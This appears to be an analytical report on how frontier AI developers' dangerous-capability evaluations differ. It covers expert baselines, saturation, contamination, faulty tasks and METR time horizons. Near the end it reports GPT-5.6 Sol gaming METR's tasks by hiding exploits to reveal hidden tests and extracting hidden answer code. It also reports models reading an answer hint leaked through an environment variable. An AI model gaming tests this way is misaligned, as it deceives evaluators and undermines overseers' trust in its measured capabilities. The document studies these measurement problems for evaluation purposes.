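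A developer can also change a test by replacing easy tasks with hard ones. OpenAI did this with its internal capture-the-flag set, a set of hacking challenges like those in Cybench. Models had solved nearly all of the original challenges, so OpenAI built a new set of 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set.

Selecting tasks that one model failed puts that model at a disadvantage. For example, two equally capable models, A and B, might each solve half of 200 challenges, with little relation between the ones they solve. If a developer keeps only the 100 that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, a gap created entirely by the selection.

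OpenAI's case is less extreme, since it chose challenges with low solve rates and successive models from one company probably have similar strengths. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures may still have been bad luck, so it might do better if it tried those challenges again. Results on the new set therefore probably overstate the progress from GPT-5.3-Codex to Sol. They would also make a rival's model look stronger relative to GPT-5.3-Codex than it is.

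Developers can avoid this bias by choosing tasks without looking at how any model performs. For its second version of ExploitBench, for example, OpenAI chose flaws by their disclosure date. Developers can also select hard tasks using models from several companies, so that the disadvantage doesn't fall entirely on one company's model.

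## The human experts that models are compared with

A score of 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test means little without a human baseline. A developer that compares it with the average expert's 22.1% can claim that its model performs above expert level, while one that uses OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31% can claim that its model stayed below the level of concern. Using different baselines doesn't change the gap between two developers' scores, but it can make equal scores look unequal.

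### Choices behind an expert score

A human baseline summarises how a group of recruited people did on a test, but "expert" can describe people with very different qualifications. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, has written criteria that required technical experts to have a PhD in the relevant field, be well on the way to one, or have specific weapons expertise. Twelve people qualified in biology. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That suits a measure of general intelligence, but it would presumably set a very low bar on a virology test.

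Biologists also specialise. According to OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5, SecureBio gave each expert questions tailored to that person's field. Models answer every question. Tailoring probably raises the experts' scores, so a model's lead over them looks smaller than it would if they had all taken the full test. Tailoring is reasonable, because someone who needs help with a poxvirus would ask a poxvirus specialist.

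Tailoring also means that each expert answers fewer questions, so luck affects individual scores more. Suppose every expert had the same 22.1% chance of getting any question right, and each answered 25 questions. Their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the top fifth would score above roughly 29%. That is close to OpenAI's 31% threshold, even though these experts all have the same ability. A threshold taken from the upper end of scores on short tests therefore partly reflects luck.

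Time, internet access and pay affect how well experts perform. McCaslin and colleagues point out that experts need as much help to show their ability as models do, and that a poorly motivated group produces a low baseline, which makes the model seem riskier than it is. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, took unusual steps to avoid this. It paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began, and gave everyone who attempted a task the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant.

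*TasteVal* had at least two people try each task and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The better of two randomly chosen experts will on average be at the 67th percentile of all experts, and the best of four at the 80th. This kind of baseline therefore rises with every extra participant, even if the experts are no more skilled.

### The four expert baselines in OpenAI's July report

OpenAI compared the GPT-5.6 models with human experts on four biology tests:

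| Test | Experts | Indicative threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists, mean 22.1% | 31% | 78th percentile (30.8%), rounded | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience | 54% | 80th percentile | 43.5% (Sol) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 48.0% (Sol) |
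| Tacit knowledge | Number not stated | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) |

In its descriptions of these tests, OpenAI doesn't say how long the experts had, whether they could look things up or what it paid them. It also gives no error ranges for the human scores, which matters because the groups are small. There is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that 12 randomly chosen experts all fall below the true 80th percentile.

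The virology results allow a rough estimate of the error in the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench. If the virology scores follow a bell curve, the gap of 8.7 points between their mean and 78th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the experts on TroubleshootingBench varied as much, the standard error of their 80th percentile, 36.4%, would be nearly 5 points, and its 95% range would be about 27% to 46%. Sol's 48.0% is above that range, but Sol's score has its own standard error of 4 points. With both errors included, its lead of 11.6 points is just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. The virology result is much more certain, because no plausible error in the baseline could account for a gap of more than 24 points.

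Different reports also label the same numbers differently. In its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI described 22.1% as the score of the median virology expert and 54% as the "consensus expert baseline" on ProtocolQA. In July it described 22.1% as a mean and 54% as an 80th percentile. It also began comparing virology scores with 31% instead of 22.1%. These changes didn't affect any verdict, because the models scored far above both virology figures and below 54% on ProtocolQA.

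The 30.8% behind the virology threshold may also need checking, because OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives 30.8% as the experts' score on a different SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The match may be a coincidence, but a developer that wants to adopt the threshold should confirm the figure against SecureBio's own data.

### When the choice of statistic decides the verdict

OpenAI has published three expert figures for its tacit-knowledge test. The median expert scored 57%, according to OpenAI's 2024 report on o1, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, according to the GPT-5 report. The third figure, the consensus score of 80%, is much higher because it comes from a vote among the experts, which cancels out mistakes scattered across different wrong answers.

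Astra's result depends on which figure is used and on how refusals are counted:

| Expert figure | Astra, refusals wrong (63.3%) | Astra, refusals excluded (86.4%) | Astra, refusals correct (90.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 57% | Above | Above | Above |
| 80th percentile, 63% | Above, by less than one question | Above | Above |
| Consensus, 80% | Below | Above | Above |

One argument for using the consensus figure here is that Astra's score also comes from a vote. But 32 answers from one model will share more mistakes than answers from a group of people. The individual figures also seem more relevant to the threat, because OpenAI's High level is about helping a novice, and a novice would already benefit from an adviser as good as one competent expert. By that standard, a threshold of 80% is rather lenient towards the model. OpenAI offsets this by also reporting the score with refusals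 counted as correct, and it has treated all its recent flagship models as High in biology anyway.

ProtocolQA is the one High-level biology test on which every GPT-5.6 model fell short. Sol's 43.5% is 10.5 points below the 80th-percentile expert, but it may be no worse than the average one. OpenAI's July report gives no mean for the 19 scientists. If their scores follow a bell curve, the mean is

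54 − 0.84 × (standard deviation),

so Sol would beat the average expert if the standard deviation is more than 12.5 points. The other tests give some idea of what is likely:

| Spread of expert scores | Standard deviation | Implied mean | Sol's 43.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the tacit-knowledge test | 7 points | 48% | About 5 points below |
| Same as on the virology test | 11 points | 44.5% | 1 point below |
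| Wider than on either | 15 points | 41% | About 2 points above |

Sol's score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so none of these differences would be clear evidence either way. Sol seems close to the average PhD scientist on this test and probably well below a scientist in the top fifth. If OpenAI's April label was right and 54% is a consensus score, the average individual score could be considerably lower. On the tacit-knowledge test, the consensus score was 23 points above the median. A similar gap on ProtocolQA would put the median at 31%, well below Sol's score.

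If the threshold had been the mean, OpenAI might therefore have reported that GPT-5.6 passed all four High-level tests instead of three. This would not have changed OpenAI's decision, but using the mean could change the decision of a developer whose model scores near the threshold on most of its tests.

### Expert comparisons at other developers

Reed and colleagues audited three model reports from spring 2025 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test but Google DeepMind did not. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those, but not whether it was as good as a biologist. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

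Google's chart left out the experts, which made the model look less concerning. A developer might want to slant a report that way, but it can also leave out a baseline without intending to, and Google, unlike the other two companies, gave confidence intervals for its virology result.

Adding the expert scores created a second problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro took the single-answer version of the virology test and the experts took the harder multiple-response version. OpenAI's o3 has taken both, and its single-answer score is 37 points above the experts' score, while its multiple-response score is 22 points above. Mixing the formats therefore makes a model look more dangerous, whereas leaving out the expert baseline makes it look less dangerous. Anthropic avoided both problems with Claude Opus 4, which took the multiple-response version.

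Borrowed human baselines cause the same problem in other fields. *CogArena* (2026) runs AI agents through classic psychology experiments and takes most of its human scores from the original studies. In its visual recognition task, the images are probably easier than the photographs the original participants saw. People would probably score above the old baseline on the new images, so the agents look better than they should. The planned remedy is to test people on the same materials the agents see.

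For xAI's Grok 4, which took only the text questions of the virology test, the baseline should come from text questions too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes such a figure. Reflection AI develops open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it compared its Beam model with experts on four SecureBio tests:

| SecureBio test | Questions used | Expert figure | Beam |
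|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 107 | 21.1%, accuracy of the experts | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31%, just above the median expert | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33%, just above the median expert | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14%, above the mean expert | 37.9% |

The last three figures are round numbers that SecureBio says exceed the experts' median or mean score, so a model could fall slightly short of one and still be better than the typical expert. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives more exact values of 30.8% for the pathogen test and 32.4% for molecular biology.

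Reflection AI tested 13 models. The weakest scored 48.3% on the pathogen test and 43.2% on molecular biology, well above the experts on both. Because every model in the comparison beat the experts, that result no longer helps to rank developers on these question sets. The models' lead also does not extend to all practical work. In 2025, SecureBio had models program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The safeguards-off version of GPT-5 was far ahead of the experts on the question sets, but it scored 0.15 on this task, compared with 0.22 for the human baseline. Newer models may have closed that gap.

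### Tests with no expert score

Human baselines are rarer in cyber security. OpenAI used to sort its hacking challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels, and by April 2026 it reported only the professional ones. An in-house expert chose each challenge's level by judging what skills it required, so a model's score of 90% on the professional challenges doesn't show how many working professionals would have done as well. Another developer's expert might assign the same challenges to different levels. Records of how many teams solved each challenge in the original competitions, where they exist, would be a firmer basis for comparison.

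In biological design, OpenAI often compares models with software. For the DNA design test, the score is the share of tasks on which the model's sequence beats one from Ledidi, a free design program. For the AAV capsid test, OpenAI notes that a simple method based on an open protein model scores 0.288, less than half the threshold of 0.600. Another developer can easily repeat these comparisons, because software performs the same way every time and needs no recruiting. But they don't show how well a skilled person would do.

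Without human scores, the thresholds for these tests rest on expert opinion, which can shift quickly. In April, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern for protein binding and 80% for DNA design. By July, after a survey of 20 outside experts, it had lowered the protein binding threshold to 30% and raised the DNA design threshold to 90%. Since the two moved in opposite directions, the changes don't look like an attempt to make the thresholds harder to reach. All of OpenAI's models were far below both the old and the new levels. However, a model that scored 40% on protein binding could have been judged below the level of concern in April and above it in July.

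A developer can also use a rival's model as the baseline. Reflection AI ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available to the public. This design can test whether Beam adds to the existing danger, but Reflection AI says the results were not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a ratchet effect. If each new model only has to be no worse than the last one released, the absolute danger can keep rising while every report is reassuring.

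### Standards for collecting baselines

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They also ask for the human scores with error ranges, any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, the time and resources allowed, and how participants were motivated. A developer should repeat these details in its own report even if another organisation collected the baseline. If there is no baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

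In 2025, K. L. Wei and colleagues identified several weaknesses in the human baselines used in AI testing. Some samples were too small to give stable scores, some human participants took shortened tests, and some claims that a model was "above human average" did not make clear which humans it was compared with. To avoid samples that are too small, they recommend a power calculation, which works out before the study how many people it needs.

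The virology results can illustrate such a calculation. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, a study needs about 30 experts to estimate their mean with a standard error of 2 points. Estimating the 80th percentile equally well takes about twice as many, because fewer people score near it. OpenAI's groups of 12 and 19 are too small by this measure, and even the 36 virologists are enough only for the mean. Suitable specialists are scarce and expensive, so a single developer may not want to pay for a larger study. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting, in which 15 experts each receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus bonuses for high scores. The experts' mean is 62%, with a 95% range from 51.7% to 72.3%, so even this study could not establish whether an AI system that scored 65% was better than the average expert.

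*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that people and AI systems should have the same instructions, answer format and tools. Identical conditions are not always the fairest, since a person may need a clearer layout or more time to read, but evaluators should report any differences.

Developers could avoid much of the cost and most of the mismatches by sharing one set of human data for each public test. The test's maker would recruit the experts once, use the recommended format and publish their results for each question. A developer that ran only part of the test could then calculate the experts' score on that part. The results would also stay useful when the test changes. The July 2026 release of the virology test has 279 questions, down from the 322 that OpenAI used for Astra, and the experts' average of 22.1% may include answers to questions no longer in it.

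## Tests that are too easy, too hard or faulty

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Two models always solve 96 of them, and the other four are hard. Model A solves a hard task 25% of the time and model B solves one 75% of the time. On average, A scores 97% and B scores 99%. On a test with only hard tasks like these four, they would average 25% and 75%.

If two of the four hard tasks are faulty and no model can solve them, the averages become 96.5% and 97.5%, which halves the gap between A and B. The chance that A ties with B or beats it in a single run rises from 11% to about 26%.

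Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, both scored 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran (*Section 3*). On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. The Firefox test separated them even more clearly. If the models had come from different companies and Cybench had been the only shared test, they would have looked equally capable. They may also have differed on Cybench itself. The news site AI World describes Opus 4.6's result as roughly 100% at pass@30, in which case the model may have needed many attempts at some tasks.

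The UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI published in July, show a milder case. On expert-level hacking challenges, Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6. Sol's range extends past 100%, and if these are 95% margins, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about 20% of the time. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol finished in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the harder test gives better evidence that Sol is stronger.

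General benchmarks also saturate. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on a popular coding test but spread over 9.1 points on a science reasoning test. The two tests measure different skills, so saturation may not fully explain the difference in spread.

### Scores near the bottom

A test that is too hard also hides differences between models. Suppose a task requires ten consecutive steps. A model that completes each step 50% of the time finishes the task 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), and one that completes each step 70% of the time finishes it 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). On a test of 50 such tasks, the first model would almost always score zero, and the second would score zero about a quarter of the time. A third model with 90% success per step would score about 35%. Scores can therefore stay near zero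 while models improve over several generations, then jump.

Two biology tests that OpenAI retired with GPT-6 Astra had scores close to the floor:

| Model | Protein binding | DNA design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Indicative threshold | 30% | 90% |

Neither column shows a steady rise, although these models improved greatly on other tests. Scores in the DNA column vary slightly more than chance would produce if all 550 tasks were independent. But the tasks involve only 11 DNA-binding proteins, so the real margin of error is probably wider.

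The protein-binding scores are strangely low. In each task, the model sees five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target, and OpenAI does not tell it how many do. Choosing one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, or 59% of the time within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). The July scores are based on four attempts, and all are far below 59%. A likely reason is that the models chose several candidates, since OpenAI had included only proteins that standard software rated as promising. If so, the scores partly measure whether a model infers that only one protein binds.

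A leaked clue could also inflate scores. OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had worked out the number of binders from an environment variable whose name included "single_true". A model that guessed using this clue could score about 59%, nearly twice the indicative threshold, without knowing anything about proteins.

A score near zero is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to draw it out. They need to use a version that won't refuse and give it suitable tools, enough time and several attempts. Astra also scored 0.0% on protein binding with its safeguards off, so refusals probably don't explain the score, but the model could still have misunderstood how many proteins to choose.

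Astra's cyber results show how much a test's setup can matter. The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real products. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra had many subordinate agents and more than a day to work. The first browser build it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but after another 12 hours Astra had adapted its attack to the official release. The two teams may have attacked different products and meant different things by "hardened", so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from Irregular's result that Astra could not break into a well-protected browser.

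Seven failures are also weak evidence because the sample is small. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contained a test's answers, or material that gives them away. If a share c of the answers leaked, the model gets all of those right, and it solves a share a of the others, its score is

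c + (1 − c)a.

If a model can solve 50% of a test's questions itself and has memorized the answers to 40% of them, spread evenly across those it can and can't solve, it will score 70%. Two equally capable models could therefore score 20 points apart because one developer collected its training data later or filtered it less carefully.

ExploitBench is vulnerable to this. Anthropic explains that the test's 41 flaws all have published fixes and come from a public list, the V8 Exploit Tracker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates them all to 2024 or later, though one that OpenAI mentions has a 2023 identifier. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview still had the best result in May 2026, completing 62% of the steps on average. Less than four months later, Astra scored 100% under a more generous rule that combined five attempts.

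OpenAI gives an example of how memory may have helped. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but could not exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code on the target. Attacks that use old flaws endanger anyone who has not updated their software, but this result is not evidence that Astra could exploit the flaw in the task or a new one.

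These concerns led OpenAI to build its second version of the test, whose 20 high-severity flaws come from 13 releases of Chrome:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| OpenAI's version, 20 newer flaws | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits | No score |

Contamination can't account for the whole 61-point fall in Astra's score, because the tests differ in other ways. The original test gives partial credit for intermediate steps, while the newer one measures whether the model can run its own code, including in official Chrome releases. OpenAI also warns that some of the newer flaws may not allow a model to run its own code, so a score of 100% may be impossible. If five of the 20 flaws were unusable, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra would have achieved about half of that.

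Comparing OpenAI's two models is more informative. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the old flaws to 33.5 on the new ones, or to 27.5 with Sol's higher score. If Astra had led only because it remembered more old flaws, its lead should have shrunk. Sol's original score was too close to the maximum for the older test to show a lead this large. Astra's score on the new flaws could be off by as much as 20 points because there were only 20 of them, but Astra is still likely to be better than Sol at exploiting unfamiliar flaws.

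That reasoning can't be applied to Opus 5 because OpenAI doesn't report any rival's score on the newer version. Some of Astra's 30-point lead over Opus 5 on the original test could therefore be due to contamination, but how much is unknown.

SRE-Bench partly guards against leaked answers, since its 262 tasks come from 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. OpenAI lists 88.0% for Astra, 55.9% for Sol and 12.5% for Opus 5. Sol and Opus 5 were 8.5 points apart on ExploitBench, so the 43-point gap here suggests that something besides skill may have held Opus 5 back, such as refusals or the harness, which private tasks don't control for.

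### Faulty questions and hidden ceilings

If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. A test can therefore be saturated well below 100%. OpenAI's first grader for SEC-bench Pro imposed a similar ceiling because it could not always trace flaws to the right files.

Wrong official answers can also reverse a ranking. In the example at the start of this section, A averaged 96.5% and B averaged 97.5% when two tasks were faulty. If the fault is instead that those tasks have wrong official answers, and A makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answers, A gains two points and moves ahead with 98.5%.

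In July, OpenAI reported that its new models had scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on two biology tests, and suggested that saturation and noise could explain both falls. The tacit-knowledge test has only 60 questions, so a fall of a few points could easily be noise. Some of its official answers may also be wrong. The experts' most common answer matched the official one on only 80% of the questions, so at least one of the two was wrong on the other 12 or so. If the official answer is wrong on half of those, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%.

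On the second test, TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored 48.0% and Astra 48.4%, which suggests that scores have levelled off. Saturation is a more surprising explanation here. Some questions may have several good answers, of which the grader accepts only one. Refusals could also have hidden an improvement, because Astra's score rises to 63.5% if they count as correct. Experts could help settle this by reviewing the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

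Scores on the AAV capsid test have changed even less. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, almost exactly what Sol and Astra scored later, and the indicative threshold is 0.600. The scores may be similar because all three models trained similar prediction software on the same 5,000 examples, or because noise in the laboratory measurements limits the score. If repeating the experiment gave results that correlated with the first set at r, even a perfect prediction would score only about √r. If r were 0.36, the limit would be 0.6, and almost no model could cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. OpenAI doesn't give r in its description of the test, so readers can't tell how much a score below 0.600 should reassure them.

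The DNA design test had a different weakness, because it used another AI model's predictions as the official answers. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model was improving at biology or just copying the predictor's mistakes. A developer whose model had learned those mistakes would report a higher score, even though the model's designs would work no better in a laboratory.

### How the shared set shrinks

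Models now saturate tests within months. According to the news site Parameter, OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on the company's cyber security challenges in three months of 2025. By July 2026, Sol had saturated the harder set that replaced them, and OpenAI retired that set in September.

Developers respond to saturation at different times and in different ways. Suppose two companies run the same six tests. One replaces two of them with private tests in July, and the other replaces a different two in November. Each still runs six tests, but they now share only two. More capable models saturate tests faster, so the overlap tends to shrink just as comparisons matter more.

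A developer can track changes in its own models by running an older one on each new test, as OpenAI did with Sol, but this doesn't show how its models compare with a competitor's. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench has the same limitation. Astra broke into 10 of the test's 22 targets and Sol into one. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs because nearly all the flaws were previously unknown. This protects users but prevents other developers from running the test.

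OpenAI has moved towards private data in biology but has adopted more public tests in cyber security. Public tests make developers' results easier to compare than private tests do, but they are more exposed to contamination. A test with public methods and private questions could make results comparable and reduce contamination if an outside organisation ran it for every developer.

### What a saturated test still supports

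A saturated test can still be good enough for a safety decision. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. If a developer's safety framework calls for protections whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a near-perfect score is a reason to apply them, even if it's unclear how much risk the model adds.

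According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company relied on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments when it decided on August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until September 1, so waiting for a more exact measurement would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

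If one developer's model scores 96% on a saturated test and another's scores 99%, neither developer can use the result to claim that its model is safe, and the three-point gap doesn't justify weaker safeguards for the lower-scoring model.

However, this reasoning becomes less useful as more models reach a test's ceiling. Developers who follow it would take the same precautions for a model that barely reaches the ceiling as for one far beyond it, and contamination could lead them to restrict a model unnecessarily. It also can't show which of two risk levels a model has reached. To place Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI relied partly on experts who watched it break into a real browser and operating system.

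## Tests of autonomy and AI research

Safety frameworks cover AI research because a model that speeds up the development of later models would leave less time to notice and fix other dangers. Developers test how close a model is to doing this work by giving it long programming tasks, having it train and tune other models, or asking it to reproduce the results of published papers. Some also estimate how much AI already speeds up their own research.

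### Public tests and private replacements

OpenAI rebuilt its set of AI-research tests for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench because it was becoming saturated, and OPQA because models had no way to solve some of its problems under the test conditions. The new set has five tests, and OpenAI used the same five for GPT-6.2 in November:

| Test | Task | What another developer would need to match it |
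|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 failures in OpenAI's experiments | OpenAI's private code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write faster low-level programs for OpenAI's own chip | OpenAI's hardware |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | The same starting program and target |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small model at a stated task | The same 12 pairings of model and task, and the five-hour limit |
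| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science competition problems | The same problems and reference solutions |

Only OpenAI can run the debugging and chip tests. NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised build on public work, but OpenAI changed PostTrainBench and MLE-Bench in ways that affect scores. For example, another developer that reports results on the full PostTrainBench gives its model ten hours, twice as long as the Lite version allows.

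MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, originally compared models with people who had entered the same machine-learning competitions. The revised version keeps the most informative problems and adds new ones from 2025 and 2026. A model can check its score on the hidden test data up to three times and improve its solution between checks. OpenAI then ranks the result against strong solutions that it generated with extra computing power. Other developers can't calculate a comparable score from the public competition data alone, because the rank depends on those reference solutions.

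The NanoGPT score is the fraction by which the model cuts the training time:

(starting time − new time) / starting time.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training runs about 3.6 times as fast as at the start. A 10-point lead by one developer over another represents a much larger speedup near the top of the scale than near the bottom, because going from 0% to 50% doubles the speed, and so does going from 50% to 75%.

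OpenAI found that models at higher reasoning effort sometimes tuned too narrowly to the evaluation on PostTrainBench Lite, which lowered their scores. A developer that reports results only at the highest effort level could therefore understate what its model can do.

OpenAI's five tests do not include PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, or RE-Bench, which Google DeepMind used in 2025.

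Anthropic relies heavily on private evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR lists the evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: internal suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, thezvi quotes METR's account of an internal benchmark of unpublished research tasks, each worth about a month of academic work. The model solved a clear majority. This benchmark may be better evidence about real research than a public coding test, but no OpenAI model has a score on it.

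### Broken tasks in the SWE-bench tests

For years, the easiest way to compare developers in this area was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real open-source projects. The model reads the code and a description of the bug, then writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Another OpenAI audit that year found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

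The faults affect comparisons most among strong models. If the faulty tests rejected every repair that a model worked out for itself, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that had memorized the original repairs could score higher, because the tests accept those. If one of two equally good models had memorized the repairs for half of the 82 faulty tasks, it would lead by about 8 points.

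Differences between much weaker models are more trustworthy, since most of their failures probably aren't caused by faulty tasks. But OpenAI audited only the tasks that models tended to fail, so there may be more than 82 faulty tasks. To rescore both models without the known faulty tasks, readers need each developer to publish its result for every task.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR runs its own tests on several developers' models and expresses the result as a time horizon, which describes how long a task the model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. The calculation has four steps:

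1. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing people or by estimating.
2. The model attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

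eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

METR has measured human times for only a few of its longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. If tasks that METR lists at 16 hours take people eight, a model that solves half of them has a horizon of about eight hours rather than 16. An error like this affects every model in that range, so it could make the horizons of two developers' models too long without changing their ranking.

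METR also changes its task set. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says the new task set raised that estimate to about tenfold a year. Horizons measured on the old and new task sets are therefore not closely comparable.

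### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

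METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the runs that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so that part of the curve is mostly guesswork.

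A small example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those runs are dropped and 60% if cheating counts as success. With b at 1, a curve through that one point gives horizons of about 7, 12 and 24 hours. If cheating also works well on the longest tasks, the success rate barely falls with task length, so the curve is flatter. With b at 0.25, the same 60% would give a horizon of 81 hours, far longer than any task in the set.

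None of the rules measures how well a model can do the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task properly but did not try, while counting it as success credits the model with programming work it did not do. A safety assessor would not want to ignore those runs either, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test system is itself a worrying skill.

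Under METR's usual rule, Transformer places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That ranking may understate Sol's ability, since a model that cheats more loses more points. METR believes that prompts and task wording can also change how often models cheat. OpenAI suggests that Sol's behaviour may come from training it to follow instructions and persist. A tester could get some of the missing data by closing the loopholes, stating the rules more clearly and repeating the affected tasks.

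Developers' own tests have the same problem. On tests such as PostTrainBench Lite, scores also depend on how well an automated judge detects cheating. If one company's judge misses half the cheating runs and another's catches nearly all, the company with the weaker judge will report higher scores for an equally capable model.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, while the most widely used independent measure of autonomy contributed little.

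### Estimating how much AI speeds up a company

Anthropic also tries to measure whether its development as a whole is getting faster. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI, and checks whether that number is rising faster than before.

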